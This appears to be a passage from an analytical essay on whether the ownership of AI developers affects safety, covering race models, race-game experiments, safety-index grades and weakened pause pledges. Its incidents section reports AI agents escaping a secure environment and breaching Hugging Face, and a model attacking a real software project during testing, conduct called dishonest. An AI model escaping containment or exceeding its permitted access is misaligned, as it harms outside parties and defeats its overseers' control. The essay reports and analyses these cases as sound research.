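The nursing home research supports the idea that owners who profit less from cutting corners do it less. That probably holds for AI too, where quality is also hard to check. But the effect may be smaller because OpenAI and Anthropic have shareholders, unlike nonprofit nursing homes. They also compete in a mostly for-profit market, and Ronald and colleagues note that some nonprofit homes in such markets behave more like their competitors and put revenue ahead of quality.

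Duggan's finding is good evidence that a charity developing AI would respond to money, especially since a lead in AI could be worth far more than $3 million. It is weaker evidence that the charity would accept danger for money. California was paying hospitals to treat poor patients, so a manager could take the payment with a clear conscience. Releasing a model that the safety staff think is dangerous is harder to justify.

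The study of public utilities probably understates how difficult it would be to regulate a national AI project. A regulator that hesitates to fine one of several thousand water utilities would find it much harder to discipline the government's only frontier laboratory, particularly if the work were secret.

AI is more like the reactors for some risks and more like the garages for others. Outages and data leaks quickly drive customers away, so competition should make developers more careful to prevent them, regardless of who owns the company. Safeguards that customers dislike are closer to emissions tests, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Frontier developers are easier to monitor than 11,000 garages, which may limit cheating, but they also have more to gain from it.

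These industries offer the least evidence about the worst AI accidents, because researchers need many failures to compare owners and catastrophes have been rare. Missed tests and thin staffing could plausibly cause both small and large failures, so owners who have fewer small failures may also have fewer large ones. This inference is weakest for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, because a careful owner could miss those as easily as a careless one.

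## How much one careful developer can change a race

A careful AI developer may protect nobody if a rival builds the same dangerous system a few months later, whereas a nursing home with careful owners can protect its residents whatever other homes do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. If so, it matters little for safety who appoints that company's directors.

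Mathematical models of races are a good way to check this argument because their builders must state what each developer wants, what it knows and where the danger comes from. Their results differ on how much one careful developer can change a race, mostly because of a few assumptions.

### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Three numbers describe each team:

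- **Capability** is how good the team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- **Safety level** is how much care the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Enmity** is how much the team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level therefore affects the risk of disaster, but a higher safety level makes a team less likely to win. Cutting safety can decide the race when µ is small, but it gains a team little when µ is large, because capability then mostly decides who wins.

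Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to end in disaster. For *n* teams the two effects balance at a safety level of

µ ÷ (enmity × *n*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances when µ = 1:

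| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In such a race, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

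The researchers were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and two teams that know they are close in capability cut safety to get ahead.

Ownership enters this model through enmity. A charity that wants AI to benefit humanity should be nearly as pleased if a rival manages it, while shareholders get paid only if their own company wins. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their set-up also works for two teams that differ. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, has an enmity of 0, its rival Birch has an enmity of 1, and neither knows anyone's capability. The chance of a disaster is then as follows:

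| | Both have enmity 1 | Only Alder has enmity 0 | Both have enmity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot (µ = 1) | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Skill matters little (µ = 0.2) | 90% | 75% | 0% |

When skill matters a lot, one unselfish developer removes most of the danger. Alder takes every precaution, and Birch raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.82 because it can win two times in three without taking such large risks. When skill matters little, a fully careful Alder would nearly always lose to a reckless Birch. Alder wants the safer AI to win, so it drops its safety level to 0.30 to stay in the race, and Birch chooses 0.23. Anthropic's reason for building frontier models is similar, and the example shows how much caution a developer might give up for that reason.

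### When both developers would rather slow down

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two developers that can each switch to any speed from 0 to 1 at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability the world knows how to handle, rises at a steady speed *g*. If the more advanced developer goes above the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The yearly rate of that risk is called the hazard.

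A developer's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. In this example, α = 0.3, β = 0.1, *g* = 0.5, the discount rate *r* is 0.25 a year, and the hazard is the same however far above the threshold the leader goes. If both developers race, each one's profits grow by 20% a year until there is a disaster. If both pace along the threshold at half speed, profits grow by 10% a year and there is no disaster.

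Pacing is worth 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.10), or about 6.7, years of current profit. Racing is worth 1 ÷ (0.05 + hazard) years. The two are equal when the hazard is 0.10, which is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth that both developers give up by slowing down together.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 10.0 | Racing |
| 0.12 | 6.7 | 5.9 | Either |
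| 0.20 | 6.7 | 4.0 | Pacing |

Below 0.10, pacing can't last, because each developer would do better by racing whatever the other did. Above 0.10, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning neither developer can gain by abandoning it alone. Between 0.10 and 0.15, racing is an equilibrium too. Both developers would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if the other is determined to race.

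The upper limit is (1 − *g*)α = 0.15, the annual growth from its own progress that a leader gives up by slowing to half speed. In return, it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If the hazard is above 0.15, slowing is worthwhile even against a rival that never slows, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

These results assume that companies care only about profit, and even so leave room for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh add that companies that also counted society's losses would find it easier to pace. Suppose the hazard is 0.08, a level at which two profit-seekers would race, but Alder's owners also count the harm a disaster would do to the public, which they think would be as great as their own lost profits. Alder will then act as if the hazard were 0.16 and be willing to pace, but Birch will still act on 0.08 and race.

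If Alder is ahead, it can slow down and keep the world safe until Birch catches up. After that, Birch alone determines how far the most advanced AI is above the threshold. Alder would lose profits by staying slow without reducing the danger, so it would do better to race as well. In this model, a careful owner matters most when its developer is in the lead, and a larger lead keeps the world safe for longer.

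A careful leader could do more if the hazard were between 0.10 and 0.15. Birch would then prefer joint pacing to joint racing, and a leader that slowed down would give Birch the chance to slow down too.

### What developers can see of each other

Developers use their best models internally before anyone outside knows about them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. A developer that secretly stops pacing can build a lead during the delay, and its rival can't respond in time.

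With a hazard of 0.12 and the other numbers unchanged, pacing can last under their formula only if the delay is shorter than about 3.2 years. At 0.11 the limit is 1.4 years, and at 0.14 it is nearly ten. Below 0.10 pacing fails even with a very short delay, and above 0.15 it can survive any delay. But whenever there is a delay, racing is also an equilibrium, however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by reporting on models before release.

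Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps developers slow down. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can use information only to decide how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's developers can use it to reward a rival for slowing down and punish it for speeding up. Real developers make decisions all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation, except perhaps in the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough.

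An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats stopping as permanent and examines how far two developers go before they stop. If the danger is high enough, each wants to stop as long as the other does too. When each sees immediately that the other has stopped, one developer's decision can end the race. When they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

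The outcome also depends on how much the developers trust each other. Suppose each thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. If both think this likely, they always race to disaster. If they think it fairly unlikely, they may either stop at once or race. If they are nearly sure that the rival is reasonable, they will almost certainly stop. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each developer may wait to see the other stop first.

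Ownership can also matter because a rival might find it easier to believe that a company will stop if trustees with no shares can replace its board. But Alder's charter gives Alder no reason to trust Birch. Anthropic's trustees might persuade xAI that Anthropic would stop, but Anthropic could still doubt that Musk would.

### Three developers and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the contest effect from the hazard externality and quantifies both. It models three developers during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses what share to spend on making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

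Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower developer knows more about controlling each new model when it builds one. A catastrophe at any of the three developers ruins them all. If no catastrophe happens, one developer wins a commercial prize, and those that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

| | Share spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
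| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one share for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule has to cut research almost to nothing because smaller cuts cause surprisingly little delay. For a research share of *x* per cent, the takeoff period *T*, in months, follows from

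2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

If the developers halve their research from 50% to 25%, the square root is 1.41 and the last bracket is 1.83. The right-hand side is then 3.59, which makes *T* 22.1 months. Halving research therefore adds only four months, because doubling the computing power used for research makes it only about 40% faster, and because each developer's stock of chips doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more of them to use later.

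A developer will accept another month of delay only if it removes enough danger. Under the common rule, the month has to reduce the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points to make up for the developers' impatience. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of those points, the hazard externality adds 0.50 because each developer counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and the contest effect adds the other 7.5.

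Gan didn't measure the contest effect that looks overwhelming here. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then chose a contest strong enough to make them do so. The two forces also multiply each other, so how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule the contest explains depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%, and the average is 65%.

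The other main inputs are assumptions too, so the model is better evidence about which forces matter than about how likely a catastrophe is. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule would lower it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap would fall to 44%. If arriving early improved the odds of winning half as much, racing developers would spend 8% on research and the risk would be 49%. If extra months brought no new safety knowledge, developers wouldn't slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

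### One developer's restraint

Gan also works out what happens if one developer commits itself to a lower research share and the other two respond as they like. The chances of winning the prize in this table follow from Gan's contest formula:

| Careful developer's research share | Each rival's share | Careful developer's chance of the prize | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the careful share |
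|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | about 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | about 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | about 1% | 57% | 6% |

The developer that slows down the most gives up nearly all chance of winning the prize and achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. That is a poor bargain for the company, but it still cuts the risk from 75% to 57%, so "no safer" is too strong. On these numbers, *Who Can Say No?* is right that one company can't solve the problem, but it underestimates how much that company's restraint helps.

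Most of the benefit comes from the careful developer's own models. If its rivals had not slowed at all, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. Their response is also uncertain. With a smaller prize, a little restraint by one developer would make the others speed up.

Gan gets this result by assuming that each developer creates a third of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all the danger comes from the most advanced developer, so restraint by anyone else doesn't reduce it. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the risk. If any sufficiently capable model might escape its developer's control, each careful developer removes one possible source of disaster. If the danger comes from reaching a new level of capability at all, only the leader's care matters, and only until another developer overtakes the leader.

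A developer might lose little by moderate restraint. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth three times what each developer keeps even if it loses the race. By Gan's payoff formula, a developer that cut its research to 10% or 5% would lose at most a few per cent of its own expected value, because its better chance of surviving nearly makes up for its worse chance of winning. At 0.06% it would lose about a fifth. A board that also counted harm to the public would have good reason to accept the smaller losses. But Gan's model omits investors and engineers who might leave for a faster rival, and the argument that ownership matters little depends on such people.

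The model offers less support for entering the race. With two developers racing, the chance of catastrophe is 53%. A third that races as hard as they do raises it to 75%, and a third that is as careful as it can be raises it to 57%. A careful developer therefore helps if it replaces a reckless one, but probably doesn't if it joins as an additional competitor. Gan warns that the model doesn't estimate how much physical danger an extra developer adds, so the comparison is rough.

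Ownership could also change how all the developers behave, not just one. Suppose all three had owners who took the danger added by their research seriously but still wanted to win. The result would be roughly the second row of the earlier table, where each developer counts all the danger its research adds, and the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. Mission-protecting ownership could therefore reduce the risk a lot if every developer had it, though still much less than a common rule would. It would reduce the risk further if the owners also cared less about winning.

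### Safety spending and publication

A mission-bound developer might prefer to keep its speed and devote more computing power to safety. In Gan's model, if all three developers raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they would also move the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. A common rule on speed, with the same share for safety, would lower it to 4%.

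A discovery that made safety research more productive would have a similar effect. Developers would feel safer and go faster, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. This weakens the hope that a careful developer can make the race safe by giving its rivals better safety methods, although most of the benefit would remain. For the same reason, Gan expects safety audits, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to leave the speed of the race unchanged.

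Gan finds that the race would slow without a rule on speed if every developer published all its findings about capability as soon as it made them. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest effect would disappear. Each developer's research would also move everyone forward together, so each would face the full danger of its own work, and the hazard externality would disappear too. The developers would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

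The result depends on every developer publishing all its research immediately. A developer that delayed publication by a few months, or kept some research secret, would gain a head start and bring back part of the contest. Gan doesn't account for foreign developers, who could also use the findings. One mission-bound company couldn't create these conditions alone. If only Alder published, Birch would have Alder's discoveries as well as its own, and a strong reason to hurry.

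### When concern for the public makes a developer race

So far, caring about a disaster has been a reason to slow down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which it makes no difference. Suppose Birch is about to deploy a system worth 100 to whoever deploys first, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs everyone an amount *D*. Alder can deploy its own equally risky system first, or wait:

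- If Alder goes first, it expects 80 − 0.2*D*.
- If Alder waits, it expects 0 − 0.2*D*.

Going first is better for Alder by 80 whether *D* is a thousand or a trillion, because Alder faces the catastrophe either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Tan calls the range of conditions in which both developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because a larger *D* makes both developers worse off without making either wait. Tan also concludes that a smaller disaster would not serve as a warning, since the prize for being first would remain.

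*D* cancels only if Birch goes ahead anyway and the risk is the same whoever deploys. It would not cancel if Alder's restraint lowered the total risk, as in Gan's model, or if Birch might stop when Alder did. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players cooperate once the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the different result to timing, since their players choose before the race begins and Tan's are already in it.

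Now suppose Alder believes that its system has only a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. Going first is then worth 90 − 0.1*D* to Alder, which is 90 + 0.1*D* more than waiting. The more Alder cares about the public, the more it wants to win. A charity convinced that it is careful could therefore race harder than a company that wanted only money.

That may be the right decision if the charity's system really is safer. But several developers can each believe their own system is safer, and they can't all be right. The same mission could lead one board to slow down and another to hurry, depending on what each thinks of its rivals. A careful owner should therefore want outside evidence about whose models are safer, since its own staff have a reason to overstate the safety of theirs.

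### How people play the race

The models assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead had people play a race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They adapted the game from *To regulate or not* (2019), a model in which developers that ignore safety save money and move faster but risk a setback.

The researchers recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

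A winner who had played Unsafe might then lose everything. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk. The loser kept the points from each round and faced no such risk.

People played no more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that they would. People's general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe, as the researchers had expected it would. Participants took more risks in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, but the difference was not significant in regressions on the choices made after the first round.

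Those regressions covered 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, people who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. That result was no longer significant without an adjustment for each person's first move, and the sign reversed in simpler versions. People who were ahead after choosing Unsafe tended, if anything, to choose it again.

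If people copy their rivals, one player could make a race safer by being careful or more dangerous by being reckless. The possibility of making it safer would be encouraging for a race to the top. But the researchers looked for copying only after their predictions had failed, and each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, so they can't say that one player's move caused the other's. The danger in the game also fell only on the player who took the risk, so the game couldn't test whether people would slow down to protect others, which is the main thing a charity or trust is supposed to add.

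*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game in August 2026 with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People differed from one another far more than runs of the same model did.

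Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players and found no steady change as the number of players grew. In some of these races, they told the model what kind of executive ran its company. Without such a description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When told the executive was a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last, so the effect of falling behind reversed.

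These results don't show that the models understood the race. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Replacing "Safe" and "Unsafe" with meaningless letters also changed some of its choices. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. Still, players with identical incentives behaved very differently, which is a reason to doubt that competition alone decides how a developer acts.

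No player in either experiment answered to trustees, shareholders or a charity, and all played for the same prize. A more direct test of ownership would pay some players a share of the winnings and others a fixed fee, make accidents costly to bystanders, and let some players' backers withdraw if those players fell behind.

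## Whether safety records differ by type of developer

Real developers have different kinds of owners, unlike the players in the race experiments, so comparing their safety records is another way to test whether ownership affects safety. If ownership designed to protect a mission makes a developer more careful, OpenAI and Anthropic should have better records than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which have no outside body to protect a mission.

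### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. The July 2026 edition, still the latest as of December, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

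| Developer | Type of ownership | Overall grade | Score | Governance grade | Average of the other five domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust | C+ | 2.66 | B | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | C | 2.28 | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary for-profit company | C | 2.01 | C- | 2.0 |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit company | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | 1.0 |
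| Z.ai | For-profit in form, state direction disputed | D- | 0.88 | F | 0.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit in form, state direction disputed | D- | 0.87 | D- | 0.7 |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary for-profit company | F | 0.65 | F | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | For-profit in form, state direction disputed | F | 0.47 | F | 0.3 |
| Mistral (France) | Ordinary for-profit company | F | 0.33 | F | 0.1 |

The last column is a simple average of the published letter grades. It comes out a little low because the institute rounds letters down.

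The two developers with mission-protecting structures came first and second. If ownership had nothing to do with the grades, those two would take the top two places by chance one time in 36 among all nine companies, and one time in ten among the five American ones.

But companies with the same type of ownership also got very different grades. Google DeepMind and xAI both belong to ordinary for-profit companies, yet Google DeepMind scored 1.36 higher than xAI and only 0.27 lower than OpenAI. All the grades were low. No company did better than a D+ in existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

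The comparison is partly circular because one of the four governance indicators is the company's structure itself, and the experts look for enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic therefore gets credit for having the Trust whether or not the Trust has ever made the company safer. The evidence sheets for the previous edition, from winter 2025, weren't neutral either. The Future of Life Institute described Anthropic's structure there as "finetuned for the ability to handle extreme events with humanity's interests in mind", while its whole entry for Meta was "For-profit company".

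Leaving out the governance domain barely changes the order. Calculated from letter grades, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.45 to 0.34, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12. So Anthropic doesn't rank first merely because the index gives credit for trusts. But the experts knew which company they were grading, and a good opinion of its structure could have influenced their other grades.

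A bigger complication is that the institute relies on what companies publish and can't verify most of it, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Anthropic's best grade, a B+, is for information sharing, where one indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

### Measures that leave governance out

Tests of the models themselves avoid the circularity, because a model's answers don't depend on what graders think of its maker's board. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index based on such tests in December. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users try common tricks. Models also have to answer harmless questions, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest.

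The Future of Life Institute's experts also had results from several outside benchmarks, including two from Stanford University. Anthropic and OpenAI did best on them, DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the others, and Alibaba did better than the experts expected. These results broadly match the overall ranking. But such benchmarks mostly measure how a model behaves with its users, so a developer could do well on them and still keep poor control of the models it uses internally.

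Developers can also be compared by whether they keep their promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to write frameworks for managing severe risks. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not. The difference is between American developers and the rest. Those that published include a company run by trustees and one run by Musk, and new laws in the United States and Europe gave both a reason to do so.

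Publishing a framework requires little sacrifice from a company, but a promise to stop work could make it fall behind competitors. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model becomes too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

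### What developers promise if a rival is reckless

Developers that weakened their safety pledges differ in what they say they will do if a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards. What each developer says shows how much of its caution it intends to keep under competitive pressure.

By Anthropic's later account, its original policy, from September 2023, did not make caution depend on what rivals did. PC Gamer quotes the policy as saying that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Two revisions in 2025 changed other parts of the policy, and one of them narrowed the range of insiders that Anthropic's security had to protect against.

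Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call that version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains more fully that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

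The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
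| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is level or ahead and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row, which isn't in Anthropic's appendix, covers the case the other three leave out, where race pressure is strongest. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. The situation in the first row closely resembles that of the careful leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who can keep the world safe only until a rival catches up.

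In April 2025, OpenAI said in its new framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the risks really were different, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune reported at the time that this clause was one of the most criticized parts of the framework.

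OpenAI did not publicly change the clause when it restructured in October 2025. In May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. It began rewriting the framework in August, but in September it was still using the existing thresholds to classify its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's founding charter also has a clause for the opposite case, in which a careful developer is close to building highly capable AI. OpenAI promises there to stop competing with that developer and help it instead.

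For the other three developers, the best guide is the index experts' reading of their frameworks:

| Developer | If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps the safeguards it has planned for itself, but may go on building and releasing models |
| OpenAI | May lower its requirements after a public notice and a risk check, while staying more protective than the rival |
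| Google DeepMind | Need not apply its framework strictly, and has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments |
| Meta | Need not apply its framework strictly, and has weakened its pause commitments |
| xAI | Has no procedure that ties its own danger thresholds to decisions about release, so a rival's conduct changes little |

Anthropic and OpenAI have written the clearest clauses, and OpenAI's would at least require it to tell the public. This difference matters because outsiders can hold a company to a clear clause. But a company with a trust, a company under a charity and two ordinary companies all moved in the same direction, which is some of the best evidence that competition can weaken a promise whoever owns the developer.

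Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust, and the Trust did not prevent this one. Soon afterwards, in April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic thus weakened a promise about its own conduct and then made it easier for outsiders to check that conduct, which fits the earlier point that accepting an evaluator burdens a developer less than slowing down.

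### Oversight that loses its influence

Whether a developer keeps a promise also depends on whether the staff who oversee safety can affect decisions. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft for "ethics suppression", Frimpong's term for formal ethical oversight that has little practical influence. Frimpong used public documents, press reports and academic work to assess what oversight each company had, whether that oversight could influence a release, how strong competition was, whether staff could get a concern acted on, and what happened in the end.

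All four companies had visible principles and review bodies, but these were mostly advisory. Google spread responsibility across its engineering, legal, policy, product and research teams, which made disputes hard to settle. It also dismissed two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Meta's oversight tended to react to problems after release. Microsoft had the most developed rules and the least visible conflict, but Frimpong thinks it faced the same pressure to release products quickly.

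OpenAI, the only one of Frimpong's four companies under a charity, did not stand out. This is at most weak evidence that ownership doesn't matter, because Frimpong picked companies that were already under heavy competitive pressure and already had public controversies about oversight. A company that had kept its oversight strong under pressure would not have qualified. The study can't show that competition caused the trouble because it includes no company under less pressure for comparison. It illustrates how oversight can weaken, but not how often it does or whether a trust helps. Frimpong also did all the coding alone and had no interviews or internal records.

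### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a supposedly secure internal environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Anthropic then said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened at OpenAI.

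In another incident involving Anthropic's models that month, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on the open internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and the institute says no harm resulted. In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published its own assessment, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

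OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed embarrassing failures, but in different circumstances. OpenAI's incident had an outside victim, which would have made it hard to hide. Anthropic reported the breaches in its own evaluations only after OpenAI's disclosure, though it could probably have stayed silent longer. A government body had its own record of the British test, so Anthropic didn't control whether the public found out.

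OpenAI responded on a large scale in August, announcing stronger monitoring, more computing power for research into how its models reason, and the rewrite of its framework. It also paused some training. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, a considerable burden for a company in a race. OpenAI said the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

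*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign's critical assessment of the company a year after the restructuring, argues that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams in about two years, the last just before the breach. OpenAI disputes part of this. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The campaign also complains that OpenAI revealed several other incidents only in September, after the breach had made headlines.

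Much of the pressure on both companies came from outside. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. In October the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents.

The incidents show that neither a charity nor a trust guarantees that a developer can contain its own models, but they don't show that ordinary companies do better. A developer that never checks its logs will have no such incidents to report, and one with weaker models may have fewer to find. Other types of company have also had serious failures. The index experts criticised xAI over its Grok chatbot, which people used to make sexual images of children, and cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. A count of incidents would reflect how many people use a developer's products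 and how much the company reveals, as well as how dangerous the products are.

The July breaches also came after the index's cut-off date, so the grades for OpenAI and Anthropic don't reflect them.

### Other explanations for the ranking

Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest. Both have unusual ownership, but they also share several other traits that could make a developer careful.

The founders of both companies feared AI and chose the structures because of that fear, so they might have been careful in an ordinary company too. The dates at Anthropic support this. It published its first safety policy in September 2023, when the Trust's power to choose directors was only beginning to phase in, and its biggest retreat came in 2026, when the Trust had more power. If the Trust had been the main source of Anthropic's caution, the company's promises should have become firmer over those years, unless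 competition grew faster than the Trust's influence.

Fear of AI isn't enough, however. Musk also helped to found OpenAI out of worry about AI, and his own company got an F.

Engineers who care about safety tend to apply to companies known for it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. An ownership structure that protects a company's mission may attract such engineers and so affect safety indirectly, but a reputation for safety could attract them just as well.

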